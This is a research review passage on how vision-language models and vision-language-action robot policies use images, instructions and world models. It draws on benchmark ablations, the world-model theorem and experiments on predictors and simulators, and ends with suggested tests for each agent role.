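Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *EmbodiedBench*, tested VLMs as agents on 1,128 simulated tasks. Two sets of tasks, EB-ALFRED and EB-Habitat, require high-level household planning. In the other two, the model chooses small movements to navigate a room or control a robot arm. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with and without images:

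| Tasks | GPT-4o, images | GPT-4o, no images | GPT-4o-mini, images | GPT-4o-mini, no images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household (EB-ALFRED) | 56.3% | 58.0% | 24.0% | 31.3% |
| Household (EB-Habitat) | 59.0% | 56.0% | 32.7% | 36.7% |
| Navigation | 57.7% | 17.4% | 32.8% | 8.3% |
| Arm control | 28.9% | 16.2% | 4.8% | 6.6% |

Removing the images made little difference to GPT-4o's overall household scores but lowered its navigation score by 40 points. On the longest navigation tasks, its success rate fell from 55% to zero.

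The household planner could do without images because it received most of what it needed as text. In EB-ALFRED, the prompt lists between 171 and 298 permitted actions, from which the model can also learn what objects there are. For an action like "find an apple", the simulator takes the robot to the apple wherever it is. If an action fails, the simulator reports the failure in words, often with a reason. The model also gets ten worked examples. It still has to order the steps sensibly, but it can do that from general knowledge of housework.

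Yang and colleagues tested two of these aids on 50 of the EB-ALFRED tasks. Removing the text feedback lowered GPT-4o's success rate by 10 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 8. With so small a sample, those drops amount to about five and four tasks, so the feedback result is uncertain. Removing the worked examples lowered success to around 40%.

EB-Habitat's 50 longest tasks were an exception to its average result. GPT-4o succeeded in 64% of them with images and 36% without. The robot can travel only to furniture and containers, so it may have to visit several to find an object. Images may matter more as that search gets longer, but GPT-4o-mini scored 14% with or without them. Images can therefore still help a high-level planner when the text doesn't give every object's location.

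In the arm-control tasks, the prompt includes estimated object positions, which could explain how GPT-4o completed 16.2% of them without images. GPT-4o-mini did so badly both with and without images that its scores are weak evidence of whether it used vision.

Text-only benchmarks give agents no images. In one used by *RoboAgent* (2026), the agent gets a list of object categories at the start and then learns only whether each action succeeded. *RoboAgent* also found planning easier from text observations than from images in another household environment. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) uses a stricter protocol that hides the simulator's object list and permitted actions. Its agents get a goal, first-person images and a short message after each action. To succeed, they have to get much more of their information from the scene.

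### Visual feedback in newer models

No one seems to have directly repeated the EmbodiedBench comparison with the models of late 2026. The closest tests of acting use different tasks. In *VisGym*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 VLMs in 17 interactive environments, including mazes, puzzles and a simulated robot arm. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 46.6% success on the easy versions and 26.0% on the hard ones.

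In two mazes and two puzzles, Wang and colleagues removed the text messages that reported events such as hitting a wall. All four models in this test, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did worse on average, even though the images still showed whether anything had moved. The models evidently relied on text to learn what their actions had done.

Drawing the scenes in text characters often raised GPT-5's success rate three- or fourfold, which suggests that it could plan many of the tasks but had trouble reading the pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results were mixed. On a puzzle about correcting an equation made of matchsticks, every model did better with images, probably because the digits were drawn badly in the text version.

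Giving a model more feedback doesn't always help, because the model may not use it. Some of the models in *VisGym* kept moving into a wall after a message had reported the collision. They also did best with about four recent turns of history and got worse when they received the full history.

Agents may also fail to track their own bodies. In *HumanCLAW* (2026), nine VLMs controlled a simulated human body using only first-person images and a text history. The body's legs and feet hit something in 28 to 45% of steps. In one case, an agent's arm knocked over a chair that had been visible a few frames earlier, and the agent did not register the contact. *HumanCLAW* attributes 81% of failed interactions with objects to poor awareness of the body. Part of the cause is that the interface gave no touch feedback, which a real robot could get from contact sensors.

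Newer agents use images for some tasks. *EmbodiedBrain* (2026) gives a VLM a bird's-eye view and an overhead view of a simulated house. The agent's success rate fell from 64.6% to 48.0% without the bird's-eye view and to 49.6% without the overhead view. It kept one view in each case, so these figures don't show how well it would do without any visual input. GPT-5.6-sol also did much worse on the Causal-Plan questions without visual input, but Lu and colleagues tested reasoning about recorded actions, not control of an agent.

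### When the scene gives away the instruction

VLAs can have the opposite problem and use the images but ignore the text. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a VLA based on Qwen3-VL-4B without any instructions. It succeeded in 44.6% of attempts on 24 simulated tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model trained with instructions. With 50 attempts per task, a difference that small could be due to chance.

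The robot could act without an instruction because the scene nearly determined the task. People who record training data often repeat one task many times in a fixed scene. If a cabinet appears only in recordings of someone opening it, a model can learn to open any cabinet it sees.

Lian and colleagues express this as a limit on what training can teach. Write v for the image, ℓ for the instruction and a for the action. The information that the action and the instruction share, once the image is known, is:

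I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

H(ℓ | v) measures how uncertain the instruction is given the image. If each scene comes with only one instruction, H(ℓ | v) is zero, and a model can fit the recordings without learning what the words mean. If ten instructions are equally likely in a scene, H(ℓ | v) is about 3.3 bits, and a model that ignores the words will usually do the wrong task.

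Results on LIBERO, the set of simulated tasks that Molinari and colleagues used for their probes, fit this account:

| LIBERO tasks | Trained without instructions | Trained with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

The Goal group has ten tasks set in the same scene, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) that always did the same task would therefore succeed about 10% of the time.

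The first column shows how predictable the tasks are from the scenes. It doesn't show that a VLA trained with instructions ignores them, just as a question-only network's score doesn't show how a network that also gets images answers. The 97.4% on Goal is strong evidence that the ordinary model used its instructions there.

The problem was hard to detect from the training error, which was low even without instructions. On a large collection of real recordings, the model without instructions had a training error of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the ordinary model. Lian and colleagues call these errors comparable, though the first is about 60% higher. In new simulated scenes, the model without instructions almost never succeeded, while the ordinary model had an average success rate of 55.2%.

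Lian and colleagues' remedy, LangForce, rewards the model during training when its actions carry information about the instruction that the image alone does not. LangForce raised the average in the new scenes by 11.3 points to 66.5%, and only 2.3 of those points came from a change to the model's architecture. In a test with a real robot arm and four vegetables, the LangForce version moved the right vegetable in 97 of 120 attempts, compared with 71 for the ordinary model. With a red block, a colour absent from the training recordings, the LangForce version succeeded in 9 of 30 attempts and the ordinary model in 2. Lian and colleagues also recommend recording several tasks in each scene, which would remove the shortcut from the data.

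### Changing the words or moving the objects

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed LIBERO's tasks at test time, without retraining the models. They altered the wording, camera, lighting, background, image quality, object layout and the robot's starting pose. The following results are for two of their ten VLAs:

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% |
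| Camera position | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Wording of instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% |

Rewording caused an average drop of about 25 points, the second smallest among the seven changes. The new wording describes the same task (*DIVA*, 2026), so a model could keep succeeding either by understanding both wordings or by ignoring them. The 25-point drop still means that the wording affected many of these models, even if only by confusing them.

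Fei and colleagues therefore tried two stronger changes, the first of which was to give OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. Its success rate on the Object tasks hardly changed, and they report a significant drop only on the Long tasks. This is hard to reconcile with the LangForce results on the Goal tasks, where only the instruction specifies which task to do.

The second, more informative change kept the scene the same but named a different object in the instruction, for instance tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the robots often picked up the original object. This test is the reverse of PQB-EQA, which keeps the question and changes the scene. A model that always does the usual task in a scene must fail it. Together with those from the blank instruction, these results show that OpenVLA-OFT had learned to do particular tasks in particular scenes, at least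 on the simpler tasks.

Success collapsed when every image was black, so the models did use their cameras. But they often seem to have learned where an object usually is. Adding distracting objects made little difference to several models, while moving the target sharply lowered success. Grant and colleagues' experiments on a real arm only partly agree with this, because π0.5 reached for a displaced object when they didn't alter its activations.

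Newer VLAs are more robust overall. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that ABot-M0, with Qwen3.5-4B as its backbone, succeeded in 96.75% of standard LIBERO attempts and 80.03% of altered ones. With reworded instructions, it scored 83.9%, only slightly above OpenVLA-OFT's 81.5%. These scores don't show what ABot-M0 would do if the instruction named a different object.

### Knowledge lost in robot training

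*Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a VLM keeps its knowledge of the world after robot training. The method, Act2Answer, turns each two-option question into a short simulated task in which a robot arm has to place a cube on the picture that gives the right answer. Each of the 1,720 questions appears twice, with the pictures swapped, so always choosing the left picture scores 50%.

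The following table compares OpenVLA with Prismatic, the VLM it came from, and with Magma, a VLA whose training mixed robot data with ordinary image-and-text tasks:

| Subject | Prismatic, answering in text | OpenVLA | Magma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Shape | 85% | 64% | 81% |
| Time | 96% | 49% | 77% |
| Living things | 82% | 52% | 77% |
| Celebrities | 99% | 50% | 94% |
| State of an object | 61% | 49% | 59% |
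| Counting | 52% | 48% | 51% |

OpenVLA scored 89% on colour, so it could usually place the cube, and difficulty placing it can't explain most of the model's failures on other subjects. Its results on time, living things and celebrities suggest that it had lost knowledge of these subjects or couldn't use that knowledge to choose an action. Its counting results aren't evidence of lost knowledge, because Prismatic also scored close to chance on counting.

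The comparison between VLMs and VLAs is rough because their tasks differed. The VLMs had to report whether a named picture was visible and where it was, while the VLAs had to move a cube. PaliGemma, the VLM behind π0, scored 47% on colour in its task, and π0 scored 86% in the cube task. PaliGemma could probably recognise the colours but scored low because of the test's format.

Some of the missing knowledge was still inside the models. Probes could often identify the right answer from the middle layers, but were less accurate on the layers that produce the action. In π0, the best probe accuracy fell from 65.0% in the VLM part to 55.4% in the action part, while in Magma it fell from 75.2% to 72.6%. Kachaev and colleagues associate mixed training with better retention of knowledge. This association depends heavily on Magma, since InternVLA-M1 also had mixed training but scored between 43% and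 58% on most subjects other than colour and shape.

Robot training can thus weaken useful priors without making the model better grounded. A robot may grasp a cup well even if it can't tell whether the cup is clean or dirty.

### When competence requires a world model

Good performance sometimes requires a world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove this in *General agents contain world models* for agents that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals. They define a world model as an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. This is the probabilistic version of the transition function f.

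The theorem assumes a finite set of states, at least two actions and rules that stay the same over time. The agent must observe the whole state and be able to reach any state from any other. It must also act deterministically, so the same history and goal always lead to the same action.

The agent must be competent too. A goal's depth n is the number of subgoals that the agent has to achieve in order. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate. Anyone who can observe the agent's choices can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most:

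|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

In the proof, the agent faces a series of choices. Suppose a tester wants to know the probability P that a certain push knocks a mug off a table. She gives the agent a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can press a green button and then make n such pushes with at most k falls, or press a red button and then make n such pushes with more than k falls. A competent agent presses the button for the more likely result. As she raises k, its choice switches from red to green close to k = nP, so she can estimate P as the value of k/n at the switch, without looking inside the agent.

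The bound tightens as goals get deeper. For a push that knocks the mug off half the time and an agent with failure rate δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. Even an agent that often fails must have learned an accurate model if its failure rate stays below 1 on deep enough goals.

Richens and colleagues prove, however, that when an agent pursues only immediate results, even its optimal choices may give no information about how large the transition probabilities are. For example, an agent can know which of two pushes is more likely to work without knowing how likely either is.

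They also tested a version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed some goals completely, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The recovered model still had a low average error when the agent did well on average.

Two of the assumptions are unrealistic for robots, which see only part of a room and can't make a broken mug whole again. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and don't observe the full state. When agents choose partly at random but the environment is fully observed, the proof requires a failure rate below one half and gives a looser bound. Cifuentes also shows that a smaller family of goals is enough.

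The theorem applies only to agents that are competent across a systematic family of goals, including choices between unlikely outcomes. Success on a robot benchmark doesn't meet that condition. The four LIBERO task groups used here contain 40 tasks, and training includes demonstrations of them. In the LangForce experiment, for example, the policy trained without instructions succeeded in 99.6% of attempts on the Object tasks, but it would act the same way whatever goal it received, so a tester could learn nothing from its choices.

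The theorem does not show that an agent uses its world model to plan, or where in the network the information is. Its converse is also false, because an agent could have a good world model and still plan badly.

The bound also allows an agent to be ignorant of rare accidents. If a push breaks something 1% of the time, the error at depth 101 with δ = 0.1 can be as large as 0.015, so an agent could meet the conditions and still act as if the push never breaks anything.

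### Which roles can rely on priors

The theorem doesn't depend on where an agent's knowledge comes from. A planner could learn from text that opening a cupboard gives access to what is inside, and that would be a correct part of a transition function f. It can get much of f for household steps from general knowledge like this, but it has to estimate the current state, such as whether a particular cupboard is already open, from the scene or a reliable report of it.

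A high-level planner can rely heavily on priors when another component identifies the objects, the feedback is reliable and mistakes are easy to reverse. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* splits the work into two stages. The first explores and records the relevant objects and their states, and the second plans from that record without images. The second stage gets no feedback while its plan runs, so an error in the record can ruin the plan. In this design, the first stage is the one that needs testing for visually grounded answers.

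A component that judges progress can rely much less on priors, because it has to detect when an action didn't have its usual result. In a sample of GPT-4o's failures on EB-ALFRED, Yang and colleagues attributed 13% to stopping early after wrongly judging the task complete, and 17% to missing mistakes in the plan so far. A VLA also needs the actual position of its target, and it needs the instruction whenever a scene allows more than one task. Any component that approves an irreversible action has to predict that action's effect in the current scene, or get the prediction from another source, such as an external simulator.

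Different ablations suit different roles:

| Role | Test before use | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Remove the images, then restore them and remove the object list and text feedback | It succeeds without images but fails without text that the real robot won't have |
| Judge | Show successful and failed attempts at the same task | It gives both the same verdict |
| VLA | Name a different object in the same scene, then move the target | It does the original task or reaches for the old position |
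| Check on risky actions | Vary the starting position and the action together | Its prediction stays the same when the outcome would change |

These tests should use the model as deployed, not a copy retrained without one of its inputs.

If a team has time for only one test of a VLA, it should keep the scene the same and change the instruction to name a different object that the robot can handle. If the instruction changes from the soup to the tomato sauce and the robot still picks up the soup, it is following the scene instead of the words. Testing with a blank instruction is less useful because the robot won't receive one in use, and a robot that ignores language can pass a test that only rewords the instruction.

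## Training or attaching a predictive model

An explicit scene memory can improve a model's estimate of the current state, but a robot also needs to predict the effects of its actions. Developers have tried training VLMs to predict these effects, adding future prediction to robot policies, and giving agents a separate simulator.

How well a fix works also helps show what was wrong. If a VLM learns to predict pushes from enough recorded pushes, it had the capacity but lacked the right training. If an agent still fails when a perfect simulator gives it the result of any action it asks about, missing predictions can't be its only problem. But task scores can also rise because of extra data or computation, and a better score on questions, such as Causal Planner's, doesn't guarantee that a robot will perform better.

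### Planning by asking about the future

In *Semantic World Models*, Berg, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter version of PaliGemma to answer questions about what a robot's actions will do. The model receives the current image, a list of actions as numbers, and a question such as whether a red cube will have tipped over. A small added layer turns each action into a vector that the language model can process alongside the words.

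The training data came from two simulators. For each moment in a recording, the researchers wrote questions and answers based on where the objects were some steps later. They also balanced the answers to each type of question.

A planner can then choose actions by the answers the model predicts. Someone first describes the task as questions Qᵢ with desired answers Aᵢ and weights wᵢ. The value of taking actions a in state s is:

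V(s, a) = Σ wᵢ P(Aᵢ | s, a, Qᵢ)

Suppose a robot has to push a mug to a marked spot. Two questions, each with a weight of 1, ask whether the mug will still be on the table and whether it will be on the spot. If the desired answers have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 after a short push, and 0.1 and 0.2 after a long one, the short push scores 1.6 and the long one 0.3.

On simple tasks, such as reaching a block, the planner tried many random action sequences and succeeded in 97 to 100% of runs. On harder tasks, it started with a plan from an ordinary robot policy and adjusted the actions in whatever direction raised V. This increased average success from 14.4% to 81.6% on pushing blocks together and from 45.3% to 76.0% on stacking cubes. Success at pushing blocks in unfamiliar combinations of colour and shape rose from 54% to 82%.

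The main experiments don't include a run without the actions, but the planning results are good evidence that the model used them. The image and questions stay the same while the planner varies the actions. A model that ignored the actions would give every candidate plan the same value, so the planner could not improve on the policy's first plan. The model's accuracy on questions about the future (93% in one simulator and 97% in the other) is weaker evidence, because most facts about a table stay true for a few steps and a model that only described the current image might also score well.

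Berg and colleagues' planner also did better than one that generated a picture of the future and had the same VLM answer questions about it. The two planners searched for actions in different ways, so this comparison doesn't show how much predicting answers instead of pictures helped. PaliGemma could evidently learn these effects from suitable examples, but the examples required exact object positions, which are hard to get in a real kitchen.

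### Using the inverse task to teach the forward one

A model can learn to predict the next image without written questions, but it needs recordings with labelled actions, which are scarce. In *Can VLMs Predict Future States?*, Qiu, Ziser and colleagues (2025) tried to work around this shortage with VLMs that can generate images as well as text.

The first tests covered nine VLMs without extra training. Each test compared the probability a model gave to a real sequence (an image, an action and the next image) with the probability it gave to an altered one. When predicting the next image, the models gave the real sequence the higher probability about half the time, no better than guessing. They did slightly better at the inverse task of naming the action that linked the two images. The best of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, rated the true action as more likely than a random one in 60% of cases.

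The inverse task was also easier to learn, much as ENACT's inverse puzzles were easier for most of the stronger models. Qiu and colleagues therefore trained an inverse model first and used it to help the forward one in two ways:

1. The inverse model wrote action labels for about 87,000 pairs of frames from unlabelled video. After filtering out the less reliable labels, the researchers added these pairs to the forward model's training data.
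2. In a separate method, the forward model generated up to eight candidate images for an action. The inverse model then chose the one that made that action most probable.

They had GPT-4o score the generated images on how well each showed the action's effect and whether the rest of the picture stayed the same. The table gives average scores, apparently out of 10, for the first method:

| Model | No extra training | Trained on labelled actions | Video labels and weighted training added |
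|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 0.17 | 3.26 | 3.67 |
| Liquid-8B | 0.84 | 4.04 | 4.32 |

The last step raised the scores by 13% and 7%, but ordinary training on labelled actions had already produced most of the improvement. That step combined the new video labels with a training rule that gave more weight to the parts of the picture that change. In a separate comparison averaged over three runs, removing the video labels lowered Chameleon's score by only 0.09, and removing the weighting lowered it by 0.15. Human raters slightly preferred the final Chameleon model to the one trained only on labelled actions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

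The weighting discourages forward models from copying the first image. Most of a picture stays the same after a push, so a copy can come close to the right image. Several standard measures of image similarity give such copies high scores, whereas GPT-4o gave them zero. Even after the weighted training, the models sometimes copied the first image.

Using the inverse model to choose among candidates helped on most of the sets with real actions but not on a set of simulated scenes. The inverse and forward models started from the same VLM, so they may share some mistakes.

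Learning to predict images improved question answering only slightly. On two benchmarks of spatial questions, the final models scored 0.1 to 2.4 points higher than before any of this training.

### Predicting consequences in words

A planner for household jobs may be able to predict the effects of actions in words, without pictures. Chen, Moutakanni and colleagues (2025), in *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model*, trained a VLM with 8 billion parameters to write plans that describe the consequences of each action. After "preheat the skillet", for example, it might write that the skillet is now hot and ready for the eggs. A second model, the critic, reads several such plans and scores each one, with lower scores being better. It learned to give low scores to sensible next steps and high scores to steps that came from unrelated tasks or were in a shuffled order.

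On COIN, a set of instructional videos, the VLM had to predict the next three steps from the video so far and a stated goal. It got all three right in 27.9% of cases, compared with 21.8% for the best earlier system and 10.9% for always giving the most common steps for that goal. On four-step plans from another set, CrossTask, it scored 7.2%, slightly below the best earlier system's 7.4%.

The frequency baseline shows that the VLM did more than memorise common steps, but a language model given the goal and no video would be a tougher comparison. Some of the consequences could have come from common sense instead of the scene, since preheating makes a skillet hot in any kitchen, and a language model wrote the training plans from video captions.

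Chen and colleagues report that searching for a low-cost plan raised the VLM's rating in a human comparison by 27%, from 992 to 1,261. However, the plans rated 992 were those the critic had assigned the highest cost. The difference is evidence that the critic can distinguish better plans from worse ones, but it doesn't show how much the search improves on the VLM's first attempt.

The critic also used the written consequences. Removing them lowered its accuracy at detecting when a plan had reached its goal from 96.9% to 88.1%, and from 90.1% to 64.0% on first-person kitchen videos. But the critic takes only text as input, so it can't check whether the consequences fit the scene.

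### Checking that a predictor uses the action

Song, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LaLa-World*, tested directly whether a predictor uses the stated action. Their model receives encoded images and an action in words, such as "move 2 left and 4 up", and predicts the encoding of the next image. They measured how much better the prediction is than assuming that nothing changes:

S(z) = 1 − ‖êₜ₊₁(z) − eₜ₊₁‖ / ‖eₜ − eₜ₊₁‖

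Here eₜ and eₜ₊₁ are the encodings of the current and next images, and êₜ₊₁(z) is the prediction when the model receives action text z. A perfect prediction scores 1, and returning the current image scores 0. A prediction further from the truth than the current image scores below 0.

The researchers then changed the text but kept the true next image the same. Suppose a mug moves 10 centimetres right and, for simplicity, distances between encodings match distances on the table. A prediction that is 2 centimetres off scores 0.8. If the text is changed to "left" and the model predicts a move left, the predicted mug is about 20 centimetres from the true position and the score falls to −1. If the change doesn't affect the prediction, the score stays at 0.8, perhaps because earlier frames showed which way the mug was moving.

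The amount that the text contributes is the score with the action minus the score with empty text:

ΔS = S(z) − S(∅)

Song and colleagues used these measures to compare predictors built on different language models. The Nemotron version had almost the same prediction error as the Qwen3.5 version, but its score barely changed when they reversed the direction words. Low prediction error therefore doesn't show that a predictor uses the action. Adding ordinary images and videos to the training data made the Qwen3.5 version respond more strongly to the reversals.

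They also ran a version of the test with photographs. The text described a change such as a crop or a flip, and they used the predicted encoding to rank 256 altered versions of the photograph. The score, which was the average of 1 divided by the right version's rank, was 0.856 with the text and 0.026 without it. A random order would score about 0.024. The model clearly used the text, though predicting the result of a flip is much simpler than predicting a collision.

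A predictor that responds to directions can still need exact distances. When the researchers replaced the numbers with words like "slightly" and "far", success at moving an agent past a wall fell from 95.8% to 83.3%. On Push-T, which involves pushing a T-shaped block into position, it fell from 81.2% to 4.2%. A planner that describes pushes only in everyday words may therefore lose the information needed to predict whether a mug will fall.

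### Adding prediction to a robot policy

*PLaW-VLA* (2026) adds a predictor to π0.5, the VLA that Grant and colleagues tested on a real arm. From past images and the instruction, the predictor estimates encodings of two future moments, and the part of the model that produces movements can use both. The full model also learned from videos without action labels, so the study includes versions without that stage to make the training data match. All scores are success rates:

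| Version | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 97.40% | 72.70% |
| No video stage, with future prediction | 96.28% | 69.05% |
| No video stage, no future prediction | 96.05% | 65.49% |

The last two rows are the matched comparison. They differ by only 0.23 points on the standard LIBERO tasks, which could easily be chance even with about 6,000 attempts per version. On the altered tasks of LIBERO-Plus, future prediction added 3.56 points.

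That gain is more convincing but still modest. The full model's LIBERO-Plus score was 2.1 points lower after further training, so the choice of when to stop training can change the score by almost as much. The predictor also passes encodings of past images to the policy. If the researchers removed these along with the predictions, some of the gain may have come from access to past images rather than from the predictions.

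To test whether the policy used the predictions, the researchers hid them from the full model while it was acting. The average success rate on LIBERO fell from 97.40% to 93.05%. It fell from 98.9% to 89.6% on the Spatial tasks but rose from 97.1% to 97.4% on the Goal tasks.

The policy had thus come to depend on the predictions, so the 4.35-point drop overstates their value. When the researchers instead blocked the predictions during the last stage of training, the policy learned to work without them and scored 96.85%, only 0.55 points below the full model. Ilinykh and colleagues found the same pattern with black frames.

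The predictor in *PLaW-VLA* also doesn't receive a candidate action. It estimates what will probably happen next as the robot carries out its instruction, so it may help the robot move without being a transition function f.

Song and colleagues also turned their predictor, which does receive actions, into a robot policy. It succeeded in 97.7% of LIBERO attempts, compared with 95.7% for a policy that started from the same language model without the prediction training. On RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, the scores were 57.3% with the prediction training and 56.8% without it.

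### Giving an agent a simulator

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine VLMs a simulator that they could choose to use. On four kinds of task, including navigation, robot manipulation and the box-pushing game Sokoban, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so an agent could try an action in it and get the result before deciding what to do. If agents' only problem were that they can't predict, an exact simulator should solve it.

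The table shows six of the nine models. The second column gives the share of tasks in which a model used the simulator at least once:

| Model | Used the simulator | Success without it | Success with it available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.8% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.1% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18.1% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22.1% | 37% | 33% |
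| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.6% | 20% | 20% |

Six of the nine models did worse on average with the simulator available, and only the two GPT-5 models did better. GPT-5's largest gain was on FrozenLake, a grid game in which a wrong move can drop the player into a hole. GPT-5's success rate there rose from 77% to 89%. The reported rates suggest that it used the simulator in 13 of 64 games. The simulator would have had to turn about eight of those 13 games from losses into wins to account for the whole gain, so some of the gain is probably luck.

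The agents also answered questions about pictures and could use a video generator as the simulator. GPT-5 never used it, and GPT-4o used it for 0.2% of questions. No model's average accuracy changed by more than about a point. Switching to a better video generator made almost no difference to the two GPT-5 models, which is unsurprising because they rarely used the first one.

Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o to help sort the cases in which the simulator improved or worsened the models' performance. On the agent tasks, models often kept simulating and replanning without making progress. On the picture questions, they often gave the generator a vague request and then misread the ambiguous video it produced. They also tended to simulate only their first guess, and a plausible video of a wrong guess could make them more confident in it. The researchers suggest simulating several possible answers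 and comparing the results.

Agents that used the simulator more often tended to fail more often, but harder tasks could cause both. When the researchers required agents to simulate before acting, average performance fell on every kind of agent task. They conclude that agents mainly struggle with deciding when to simulate, interpreting the result and acting on it.

The design of the test may explain part of the harm. As the researchers describe the procedure, each simulation uses one of the agent's limited steps, so an agent that must simulate every move would have about half as many steps for acting. Giving simulations a separate allowance would show how much of the harm comes from poor use of the simulations' results.

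Training on 531 successful examples of simulator use made Qwen2.5-VL-7B use the simulator more. Its score rose from 45% to 48% on FrozenLake and from 65% to 69% on one set of picture questions, but it fell slightly on a set the training didn't cover. The agents may need many more examples or a different training method.

### Letting software compare the predictions

Newer work leaves less for the VLM to decide. Song and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra propose action sequences, and a predictor gave a numerical estimate of how far each sequence would leave the robot from its goal. When the task was to reach a target in a simulated kitchen, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 53.1% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 17.4%, compared with 40.6% for a standard search that tried hundreds of times as many sequences. In a maze, both models did worse than the search. These results don't show how much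 the predictions helped, because the models might have done as well without them.

*ForeSay* (Xie, Yin and colleagues, 2026) included that comparison. In its simulated task, a robot arm must put an object it is already holding into a basket without disturbing anything else. At each step, GPT-6 Luna receives the current image and writes a sentence describing what the next image should show. A separate predictor estimates the results of 500 possible movements. Software then picks a movement based on how well its predicted result matches the sentence and how close it brings the object to the basket.

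This system placed the object safely in 84.1% of attempts. When GPT-6 Luna chose the movements itself, with the same information about where to release the object, it succeeded in 38.3%. The search through 500 movements could explain part of that difference, but the system also depended on having the right prediction for each movement. When the researchers shuffled the match scores among the movements, safe placements fell from 35 to 5 in 45 trials.

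Safe placement depended on how the software used the predictions as well as on their accuracy. In tests that gave the goal as a picture instead of a sentence, Xie and colleagues kept the same predictor but changed how the software compared its predictions with the picture. Safe placements rose from 35.6% to 70.1%. The original method averaged differences over the whole image, so an obstacle that filled only a small part of it had little effect on the score. The size of the improvement varied when they retrained the comparison component.

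A VLM can thus benefit from predictions when it only has to describe the desired result and software does the rest. The test covered one kind of placement with familiar objects and a known release point, and didn't include pushing.
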